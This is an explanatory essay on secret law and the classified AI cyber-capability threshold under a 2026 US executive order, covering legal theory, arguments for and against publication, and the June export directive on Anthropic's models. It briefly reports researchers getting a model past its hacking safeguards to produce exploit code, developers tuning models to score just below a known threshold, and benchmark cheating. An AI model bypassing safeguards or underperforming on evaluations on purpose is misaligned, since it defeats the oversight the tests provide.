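# Secret law and classified rules as precedents for classified AI capability thresholds

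## What secret law is and how the United States classified its AI threshold

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a process for the US government to examine the most capable AI models before their developers release them. The process covers models that do well enough on a test of cyber capabilities, which would include finding and exploiting flaws in software. The government has classified the test as national security information, so only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. Press accounts say the capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which the rule applies to a model, is classified too. A developer can therefore learn the threshold only if officials choose to share it. Governments have used undisclosed criteria before, in surveillance, air travel, export control and nuclear security. Lawyers use the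 term "secret law" for a rule with legal force that the government keeps from the public or from the people the rule governs.

### Section 3 of the order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) fills three pages of the Federal Register, and its provisions on frontier models take up Section 3. That section assigned two jobs, due within 60 days, to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks.

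The first job was to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of scoring. Officials run a model through the tasks and call it a "covered frontier model" if its results reach the threshold. The order doesn't describe the tasks or specify whether the threshold is a single score, several scores or a judgement informed by scores. It assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and a few others. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or finding that a particular model has crossed it. The law firm Cooley takes the second reading in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*. It also infers from the word "maintain" that the process will change as the best models improve. If that is right, a developer who learned this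 year that its model fell below the threshold could not assume that a similar model would fall below it next year.

The second job was to design a three-part voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government may then choose "trusted partners", organisations cleared to use the model before its general release. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often shorten this to "30 days before release". The order doesn't say how long only those partners will have the model, so the wait before the public gets it could be much longer than a month.

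Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Section 5 adds, as most executive orders do, that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer who disputes a designation cannot sue under the order itself. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, which took them off the market. Critics have since called the arrangement "voluntary" in name only, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

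The public text specifies the subject of the rule (cyber capability), who applies it and what follows for a developer that takes part, but it does not include the threshold itself. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order does not define "covered frontier model". Cooley contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. The Act presumes, for instance, that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can easily calculate whether its own model exceeds it.

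### What the government had disclosed by late 2026

The deadline for both jobs was 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but declined to describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). That report treated the threshold as classified along with the benchmark, as did *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. In the order itself, the word "classified" describes the benchmarking process, and officials may share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework, which outsiders had expected to see. The official responded that if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

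On 4 August White House staff briefed companies on the framework. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with access to the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that researchers, allied governments and firms that were not invited did not have the details. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller AI laboratories objected, and that critics told Fortune that Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start. Outsiders were also partly guessing at which companies took part. Later that month the NSA's deputy director spoke publicly about the testing programme without naming the companies in it, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

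In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers and who may read it among the questions outsiders could not answer. Its legal status became less clear on 30 October, when the government, answering a freedom of information suit, withheld a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", partly under the exemption for classified material (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Someone may have classified all or part of the document in the meantime, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely.

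Whether a document is classified matters because classification is a formal act with its own conditions, set by an older executive order, number 13526. An official with the authority to classify must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) explained in an opinion on withheld records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarizes the three levels as "top secret" for exceptionally grave damage, "secret" for serious damage and "confidential" for damage. An agency may still withhold an unclassified document, but it needs some other legal ground if a member of the public asks for it.

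The test for classifying a document depends only on the harm that disclosing it would cause. Officials apply the same test to a rule as to a list of spies, and they don't have to consider whether anyone is supposed to obey the document. People who write about secret law think this is a mistake.

### What makes a rule secret law

Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, defines secret law as any binding legal authority that the government has "classified or otherwise withheld" from the public. The Federation of American Scientists quoted this definition from his article "Coming to Terms with Secret Law". Because the definition includes authority that is "otherwise withheld", the framework could be secret law even if nobody ever classified it.

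In *The New Era of Secret Law*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, Elizabeth Goitein (2016) counts as law not just statutes and court rulings, which are the clear cases, but any government pronouncement that officials treat as binding and that sets a standard for future conduct. US courts consider whether a pronouncement appears binding on its face or whether the agency applies it as if it were binding, a test Goitein admits is somewhat circular. The requirement that it set a standard for future conduct separates a rule from a one-off order. The number of people under the rule is irrelevant, so a standard that only a handful of companies could ever meet would still qualify.

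The AI threshold is clearly general, because it applies to any model anyone may build. Whether it is binding is harder to settle. On its face it binds no developer, since taking part is voluntary. It does seem to bind officials, who "shall" set it and who need it to tell a developer whether a model counts. Goitein discusses a similar case, surveillance guidelines that set out what officials "shall" do but give nobody a right to sue and carry no penalties. She argues that when it is unclear whether such a document is law, it at least belongs to the category of general policies and interpretations that the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish. Whether the threshold also binds developers depends on what the government does to a company that stays out, which no one can tell from the order.

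Secret law is different from secret facts, such as the name of an informant or a weakness in a radar, and from secret operations, such as a planned raid or a wiretap on a particular suspect. Governments hide facts and operations more often, and most critics of secret law accept both kinds of secrecy. Goitein gives two reasons for treating law differently. Law is more general and lasts longer, so a bad secret rule does damage across many cases, often for years. Law also expresses what a society has decided about itself, and people cannot argue with or vote on a decision they have never heard of. She adds that rules give general direction and leave out names, dates, targets and sources, so there should rarely be a good reason to keep the rules secret.

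That last claim fits a surveillance guideline much better than it fits a benchmark. A test of hacking ability consists of particular tasks, and some of them might draw on real weaknesses in real systems or on what the NSA knows about attacks. The tasks are closer to secret facts. The threshold is a rule, but officials can state it only in terms of those tasks. The AI case therefore involves both secret law and secret fact, and much of the disagreement over it comes from people focusing on one or the other.

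Secret law has a long history in the United States, but it was rare for most of that history. Around the War of 1812 Congress passed three statutes about disputed territory in Florida and did not publish them until 1818. According to Goitein, systematic concealment began after the Second World War and grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She found it in all three branches of government. Opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel bind the rest of the executive branch, and at least a fifth of those issued between 1998 and 2013 were classified. Between 2004 and 2014 the United States also made 807 secret agreements with other countries, 42 per cent of all its international agreements in those years. Jonathan Manes points out in *Secret Law* (2018) that secret rules, directives and legal interpretations have governed the most controversial national security programmes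 of the period, including NSA surveillance, terrorist watch lists and targeted killing.

### What is hidden, and from whom

These examples have less in common than the shared label suggests. Comparing them with the AI threshold takes two questions.

The first is what the government hides. It may hide the text of a rule, as with the framework, or an interpretation, when everyone can read the statute but only officials know the reading they follow. It may also hide a numerical limit in an otherwise public rule, or the items on a test. Finally, it may hide the result in one case, such as whether the rule covers a given person or model. Some of the AI records withheld in October are of this last kind. Bot Mutiny describes 28 of them, nearly all emails, that tell AI laboratories which trusted partners may use a covered model before release.

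An agency can disclose one of these things without disclosing the rest, just as an examination board publishes the pass mark but keeps the questions secret. But if the NSA announced that the AI threshold was 70 per cent, a developer would learn almost nothing without some idea of what the tasks were and how hard they were.

The second question is whom the government hides the law from. Goitein calls any law secret if the public cannot see it, even if others can, but she describes widely varying degrees of secrecy. Under President George W. Bush, the Justice Department refused to show the NSA's own general counsel its legal case for the agency's warrantless surveillance. At other times the executive has shared secret law with a few members of Congress, or with whole committees. She thinks sharing it more widely helps, since more readers catch more errors, but cannot replace publication. Committees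 that work in secret have little to gain politically from a fight with the executive branch, and judges who hear only the government's side are less likely to reach the right answer.

Her definition groups the public with the governed, but the distinction between them matters for AI. In much of the secret law she writes about, the hidden rule instructs officials and affects ordinary people who know nothing of it. An AI developer, however, may know the rule while its customers, its competitors and voters do not. Some members of Congress may not know it either. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress, which suggests that those senators had not been given it. Secrecy also limits the courts, which can usually review a secret rule only if somebody knows enough about it to bring a case.

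Secret rules also differ in whether the public knows they exist. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), Rudesill proposed that the Justice Department post a public notice whenever it issues a secret opinion, so that citizens can ask Congress to look at it. The AI order does fairly well by that standard, because it publicly disclosed that a classified benchmark would exist, what it would measure and who would run it. The best-known secret interpretation in American surveillance law came with no such notice.

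That interpretation came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which sits in secret and rules on government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation. From 2006, the court allowed the NSA to use it to collect the phone records of millions of people who had no link to any investigation. This interpretation "became part of the statute's meaning", in the words of the Brennan Center for Justice, but the public learned of it only in 2013.

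The no-fly list names people the US government bars from commercial flights because it suspects they pose a terrorist threat. Officials draw it from a larger terrorist watch list, and for years travellers could usually find out they were on it only by being refused boarding at the airport.

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Many cover "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, such as lasers and sensors. The Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models with these technologies. Most of the rules are public, but the Commerce Department can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence.

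Nuclear security is a less familiar precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power plants to be able to defeat an attacking force with a specified size and weapons, which it calls the design basis threat. It publishes a general outline of this threat but gives the details only to operators and others who need to know them.

| Case | What the government hides | From whom | Who can see it |
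|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmark and threshold | Test items and the limit | The public; developers, unless officials choose to share | NSA and other agencies; some developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| AI framework | The rule's text | The public, uninvited companies, allied governments | Participating companies |
| FISA court's reading of Section 215 (until 2013) | An interpretation | The public, including the people whose records the NSA collected | The court, the agencies, some members of Congress |
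| No-fly list | The result in one case, and much of the reasoning | The traveller and the public | Federal agencies |
| "Is informed" letters | A licence requirement for one company's export | The public and competitors | The company that receives the letter |
| Nuclear design basis threat | Numerical and technical details of the attacking force | The public | Plant operators and the regulator |

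The AI rows do not match any single precedent, and the closest one depends partly on whose position you consider. A large developer that attends the White House meetings and hears the outcome for its own model is roughly in the position of a nuclear plant operator, which knows what the government expects while everyone else is kept from knowing. A small developer outside those meetings is closer to the traveller who finds out at the gate, although it can ask the government in advance whether its model counts.

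## Three views on keeping the threshold classified

Many people who argue about the classified threshold agree that the government should test AI models for hacking ability before the public can use them. They disagree about how much the government should disclose about the test. Some would keep the benchmark and the threshold classified. Others want the government to publish the rule because people and companies have to act on it. A third group would publish the criteria and procedure but keep the test tasks secret.

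### The case for classifying it

The administration has said more about why it wants early access to models than about why the threshold should be secret. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a conference in September that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", CyberScoop reported. He said a country that falls behind will struggle to catch up, and that the government wanted to keep the technology from adversaries. In May, an unnamed US official said part of the aim was for intelligence agencies to "study and exploit" new models before Russia and China knew what the models could do, according to Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026).

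Neither official was talking about the threshold, but if the review is valuable because it gives the government a head start, any disclosure that helps an adversary catch up reduces that value. A columnist at Semafor makes roughly this argument. He thinks the real use of the framework is to give the government early knowledge for cyber attack and defence, "something you'd want to keep private anyway". But his argument doesn't justify everything the government withholds. He also points out that the United States doesn't approve drugs or test cars by secret methods, and that hiding the whole process does not inspire confidence.

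A published benchmark could also show adversaries some of what the NSA knows about attacks, if the tasks draw on that knowledge. Adversaries might learn as much from what the benchmark leaves out. CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* (2026) makes this argument about public cyber benchmarks in general. They may show attackers which vulnerabilities defenders consider important enough to measure, and a skilled attacker may treat the gaps as weak points. CrowdStrike sells security software and was explaining why it prefers private tests, not defending the order. Still, the argument seems stronger for the NSA, which has more to hide. The threshold alone would reveal less than the tasks, but an adversary who knew both could estimate how much hacking ability the agency thinks American networks can withstand.

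Supporters of classification also worry about developers. The "covered" label can delay a model's general release by a month or more, so developers have a commercial reason to avoid it. A developer that could run the test itself could adjust the model until it scored just below the threshold, without making it much less dangerous. The gaming CrowdStrike describes usually raises scores instead, because companies like to advertise high ones, but in both cases the score stops measuring the model's ability. Publication can spoil a test even when everyone is honest, because published tasks and solutions end up in training data and a model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out.

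Benchmarks also age quickly. Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, warned that tests meant to stay hard for years are "saturated in months" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026), meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. When a US agency makes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, which can easily take a year. A threshold set this way might be out of date by the time it took effect. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the government to run the process as a "classified intelligence function" rather than a public rulemaking, and the NSA could then revise the threshold whenever its staff saw a need.

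The need to change a threshold quickly is a good argument against slow rulemaking but a weak one for secrecy. An agency that can change a threshold overnight can publish the new one just as quickly. Federal law already exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the usual comment procedure, so the government may be able to act quickly and still publish the threshold.

The government took its most formal position on the framework in October, when it answered a freedom of information lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny reported that they withheld the framework under three exemptions, which cover classified material, information protected by another statute, and privileged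 internal documents. Officials also said they could not reasonably separate out any part of the records for release, which, if correct, would rule out publishing even a redacted version. But agencies routinely say this when they withhold records in full, so it is weak evidence of what the seven pages contain.

Outside the government, support for the order is easier to find than support for its secrecy. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien) collects responses from staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that had recommended some of the order's measures. Brianna Rosen, who directs the institute's research on frontier security, includes classified benchmarks among the "important steps" towards managing the risks systematically. She also says the government must balance security against transparency and congressional oversight for people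 to have confidence in the result. Her colleague Theo Bearman notes that the benchmarking process has no apparent role for independent evaluators and doubts that government testers can keep up alone.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made a similar distinction. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and used to publish many of its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports while agencies put the order into effect, amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible". He wrote that its reports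 help other researchers and warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He was asking for test results, not the threshold, but he evidently did not think that the NSA's involvement required everyone else to stop publishing.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, also supports the order. It cites the order and the June export controls as evidence that the administration takes AI's national security implications seriously. A reader could accept this and still want the threshold published. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, also sympathetic, calls classified benchmarking a "notable shift" away from public discussion of AI safety. One of the unresolved questions it lists is how agencies will define the capabilities that make a model "covered".

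### The case for publishing it

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, made the classic argument against secret rules in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He described law as the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules, and asked what a ruler must do for it to succeed. He answered partly with a story about a king called Rex, who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. At one point Rex writes a code and decides cases by it but keeps it secret, and his subjects complain that they cannot know the rules he is using to judge them.

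This is unfair to the subjects, but Fuller also argues that a person can use a rule to decide what to do only if she knows what it is, so a secret rule can guide only the official who applies it. Even if Rex's code is wise and he applies it consistently, his subjects can follow it only by luck.

Fuller anticipated the objection that hardly anyone reads the law. He answered that the few who do read it influence the many who copy them, that people can't criticise a law they haven't seen, and that without publication nobody can check whether officials are following their own rules. The last two answers apply to a hacking benchmark, which few voters would read. Fuller also treated publicity as a matter of degree. He thought that a ruler who hid every law would have no legal system, but that one hidden rule in a mostly public system is a defect that may or may not be excusable.

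*Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies these ideas to the June export controls on Anthropic's AI models. Frazier says publicity requires that the affected party know the rules that govern its conduct, and prospectivity requires that it have a chance to adjust to them in advance. The government did badly on both. Anthropic, not the government, announced the decision, and AI companies had not planned for export controls to be used this way, although a few scholars had suggested that they might be. Frazier adds that similar cases should be treated alike, and that other companies also offered models with advanced cyber capabilities.

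The government has a somewhat better case for the threshold than for what Frazier criticises. The threshold applies in principle to every developer, and a developer can ask about a model before releasing it. But a company that has to ask about each model can plan around the answers only if they are clear and consistent. Anthropic welcomed the order when Trump signed it. Frazier reports that after the export controls, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

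Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, raised a more practical problem on the day of the signing. Most employees of AI laboratories have no security clearance, so if the threshold is classified, the researchers training a model may not know whether the rule covers it, even if someone else at the company does. Ball called the secrecy "egregious" and saw little benefit in it, since he doubted that intelligence agencies could do much in 30 days to make a model safer. He also bet that officials were hiding that they would fail to agree on anything better than a limit on the amount of computing used in training.

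By late June OpenAI had also restricted its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of companies at the government's request. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that the voluntary programme had become a licensing system and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Fuller's Rex had a code and hid it, whereas Ball suspected that there was no settled standard to hide. The Semafor columnist reached a similar conclusion about the framework, writing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". If they are right, publication would be embarrassing but would give developers little guidance.

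Goitein is more concerned with the quality of hidden rules. A public rule improves partly because people who dislike it can read it. They find mistakes, argue about them in court or in the press, and pressure legislators to change the rule. Secrecy removes this source of correction, because the only people who can see a mistake are those who made it or benefit from it.

The AI framework did get some criticism before officials finished it. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. But those companies share an interest in rules that large laboratories can meet easily, and none of them had much reason to point out a fault that would hurt a smaller competitor. Anyone can examine and criticize a public benchmark. CrowdStrike reports that Dreadnode, an AI security firm, studied a public hacking test called Cybench and found that more than a third of the passes on individual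 tasks involved cheating, for example by searching for published accounts of the attacks. CrowdStrike rightly cites this as a weakness of public tests, but outsiders were able to find this serious fault because they had access to the test.

Protect Democracy's lawyers fear abuse as well as error. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the first records they received, in September, ran to 132 pages with almost everything of interest blacked out. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, told Marcus that when only a few of the most powerful political and economic actors know the criteria, the result is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". An official could apply a hidden threshold strictly to one company and generously to another, and nobody outside could tell. Gizmodo notes that the administration had already designated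 Anthropic a supply-chain risk this year, after a dispute over military use of its technology. That doesn't show that officials have used the threshold against the company, but that kind of history makes outsiders want to check whether they have.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories included Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left, and the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. They argued that Congress needs to read the framework while drafting its own AI laws, and that sharing it only with the biggest companies could entrench those companies' models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the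 August briefing.

Nolan reported that the framework appeared to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that companies working with them did not know whether they could submit one. Some people thought the exclusion would help these companies catch up because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others feared that customers would move to closed models that looked "government-approved". If the framework were published, these companies could at least find out whether it covers their models, probably from a single sentence.

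The coalition accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. It asked for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" but not for the benchmark's tasks. Its position is therefore close to that of the people who would split the rule into public and classified parts.

Some critics also think secrecy will reduce trust in the United States abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raised this concern in June. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, suggested more specifically that European customers may not want a model that an American spy agency has examined before its release.

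### The case for splitting it

Hammond welcomed Trump's signing of the order and proposes a way to keep the test secret without hiding the whole process. AI laboratories already publish their models' results on tests of biological and cyber risk without revealing the questions. The NSA could do the same, he argues, by writing a private benchmark and opening a portal where anyone could submit a model for testing. A portal would let a small developer learn how its model compared with the threshold without seeing the tasks. It would also let a developer keep submitting versions until one scored below the threshold, so the NSA would probably have to limit the number of attempts. Hammond would rather leave the main work to CAISI, a civilian body, which could put sensitive findings in a confidential annex.

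De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the fullest version of the split between published limits and classified technical detail. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. But she notes that in export control the government has long published limits on encryption by key length in bits, and on hardware by performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified, so a company could measure its product and work out its obligations. She wants "the bit-length equivalent for AI".

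She would have the government publish the kinds of capability that lead to a designation, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides. The review would have a fixed time limit. A developer would get written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to a different authority. She writes that a developer cannot meaningfully challenge a determination it does not understand. The tests and specific technical findings would remain classified. Her proposal distinguishes a governance process, in which officials apply known standards, from discretion, in which the outcome depends on relationships and often on politics.

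De Mooy also thinks that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will review it. This is hard with a capability threshold, because even if the NSA published every task, a developer could not be sure how a model would score until the model existed. De Mooy proposes putting a simple public screen, such as the amount of computing used in training, in front of the classified tests. A developer would then know whether to expect a review, but not how the review would turn out. She admits that developers can get around a computing limit, for example by training more efficiently or by improving the model after the main training run.

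The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a similar but narrower project that calls for independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

There is already a small example of a disclosed criterion. David Sacks, until recently the White House's senior AI adviser, said in June that officials intended the order to cover only models that were a real leap in cyber capability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not routine updates of existing models. His description is vague and doesn't bind the NSA, but it gave developers some idea of the intended scope, and it is hard to see what an adversary could do with it.

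Rudesill, the law professor, is concerned with the safeguards around a rule that stays secret. He sees secret law as in tension with American constitutional values and thinks the country should decide openly whether to tolerate it. The argument for abolishing it rests on the rule of law, the people's right to govern themselves, and each person's ability to direct her own life. He offers an "Anti-Kafka" principle, named after the novelist who wrote *The Trial*, that would forbid secret criminal law or, in its strongest form, all secret law.

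If the country does tolerate secret law, Rudesill would add several principles to his call for public notice. Public law would prevail over secret law when they conflict. Each secret rule would normally have an expiration date and a date for its disclosure. Congress would have access to all secret law.

The principle that public law overrides secret law would matter for AI if the framework turned out to require something that the order rules out, such as a licence. Expiry and disclosure dates would suit a test that models outgrow in months. Once the NSA had replaced a threshold, it could publish the old one so that outsiders could judge whether officials had applied it evenly. Old tasks that used weaknesses nobody had fixed might have to stay secret for longer.

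Both of the other camps can object that the rule is hard to split into public and secret parts. Supporters of classification can argue that every published piece helps an adversary guess the rest, while supporters of publication can argue that officials will release generalities such as "advanced cyber capabilities" and withhold the part that decides cases. De Mooy's comparison with encryption doesn't answer either objection, because anyone can check the length of a key without knowing how the government breaks codes, and nobody has yet found a measure of hacking ability that is as simple.

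### Questions of fact behind the dispute

Evidence won't settle part of this dispute, because that part is about values. Someone who thinks citizens are entitled to read the law will want the threshold published even if hiding it does no measurable harm. But most of the arguments also depend on claims about what happens when governments hide rules, and governments have done so often enough for others to check those claims.

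1. Does a voluntary framework bind AI developers? Fuller's argument is about rules that people have to follow. If a company can decline to take part at no cost, the government is offering a service on undisclosed terms, which is less troubling.
2. When officials interpret a law in secret, do they stay close to its public text? Anyone reassured by the published order is assuming that they do.
3. Can people get mistakes corrected when they can't see the criteria? De Mooy thinks that an appeal without reasons is close to useless. If she is wrong, the government could offer appeals and publish much less.
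4. Do courts enforce rules that the government never published, and will they review such rules? A threshold that judges refused to enforce would be a weak tool for the government, while one that they refused to review would leave developers with little protection.
5. How do companies behave when they don't know exactly where an export limit lies? Ball and Frazier expect uncertainty to be costly, but a supporter of classification might hope that it makes companies careful.
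6. Is it enough that the regulated companies know the rule? If so, the government could brief every serious developer and tell the public nothing. The coalition and Protect Democracy would say that this leaves out Congress, competitors and voters.
7. Does hiding a test prevent gaming? Much of the case for classification assumes that it does, at least for long enough to be useful.
8. Which parts of an AI threshold could the government publish without giving away the others? De Mooy and Hammond need there to be some, and the parts need to be specific enough for a developer to use.

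## Whether a voluntary framework binds AI developers

Comparing the classified threshold with surveillance law or watch lists makes sense only if the threshold constrains developers in practice. The published order binds no developer, so the evidence must come from how officials have treated companies since Trump signed it. In June 2026, officials intervened in releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied.

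### The June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable, the public version, blocks a wide range of hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around those blocks and got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

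Accounts of what followed differ. An administration official said the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) relays David Sacks's harsher account, that the company had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic maintained that the technique had found only a few minor flaws, all already known.

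At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the framework, puts the deadline at ninety minutes. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

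Anthropic received the order without the full reasons for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The letter did name a general danger. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which drew on a copy, reported Lutnick's fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. But a developer could not tell from this how good a model's safeguards had to be. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

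After two weeks of talks, a second letter from Lutnick on 26 June allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos, but only to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Protect Democracy says the government has not published the list or the criteria for inclusion.

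Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless coding work. The company also promised to give designated officials expanded early access to any future model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

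### GPT-5.6 and the releases that followed

The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. OpenAI never received an order to do so. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never previously asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

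OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer, or to start with only about 20 companies. OpenAI agreed to these terms, but wrote in its 26 June launch announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders.

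CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman did not describe the changes, and that OpenAI had spoken of a green light from government leaders. A White House official rejected that phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). This statement is difficult to reconcile with Lutnick's announcement a week earlier that his department had approved Fable.

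In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration was taking over from companies in choosing early users (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One unnamed source said companies would need explicit approval for each partner. An official again replied that the companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases.

The first big releases after officials finished the framework came in September and went more smoothly. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra for a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying subscribers within days. Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that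 the administration had reviewed Astra. He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

A limited release is weak evidence of government pressure, because both companies also restrict models for their own reasons. Anthropic held back its first Mythos model in April, before any order existed. OpenAI slowed Astra down after finding that it might reach the "critical" cyber level in the company's own safety framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Because the voluntary framework is still unpublished, outsiders also cannot compare the autumn's releases with the terms that supposedly governed them.

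### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The force of the directive to Anthropic came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations. The directive was an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public comment. Commerce has often used such letters for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

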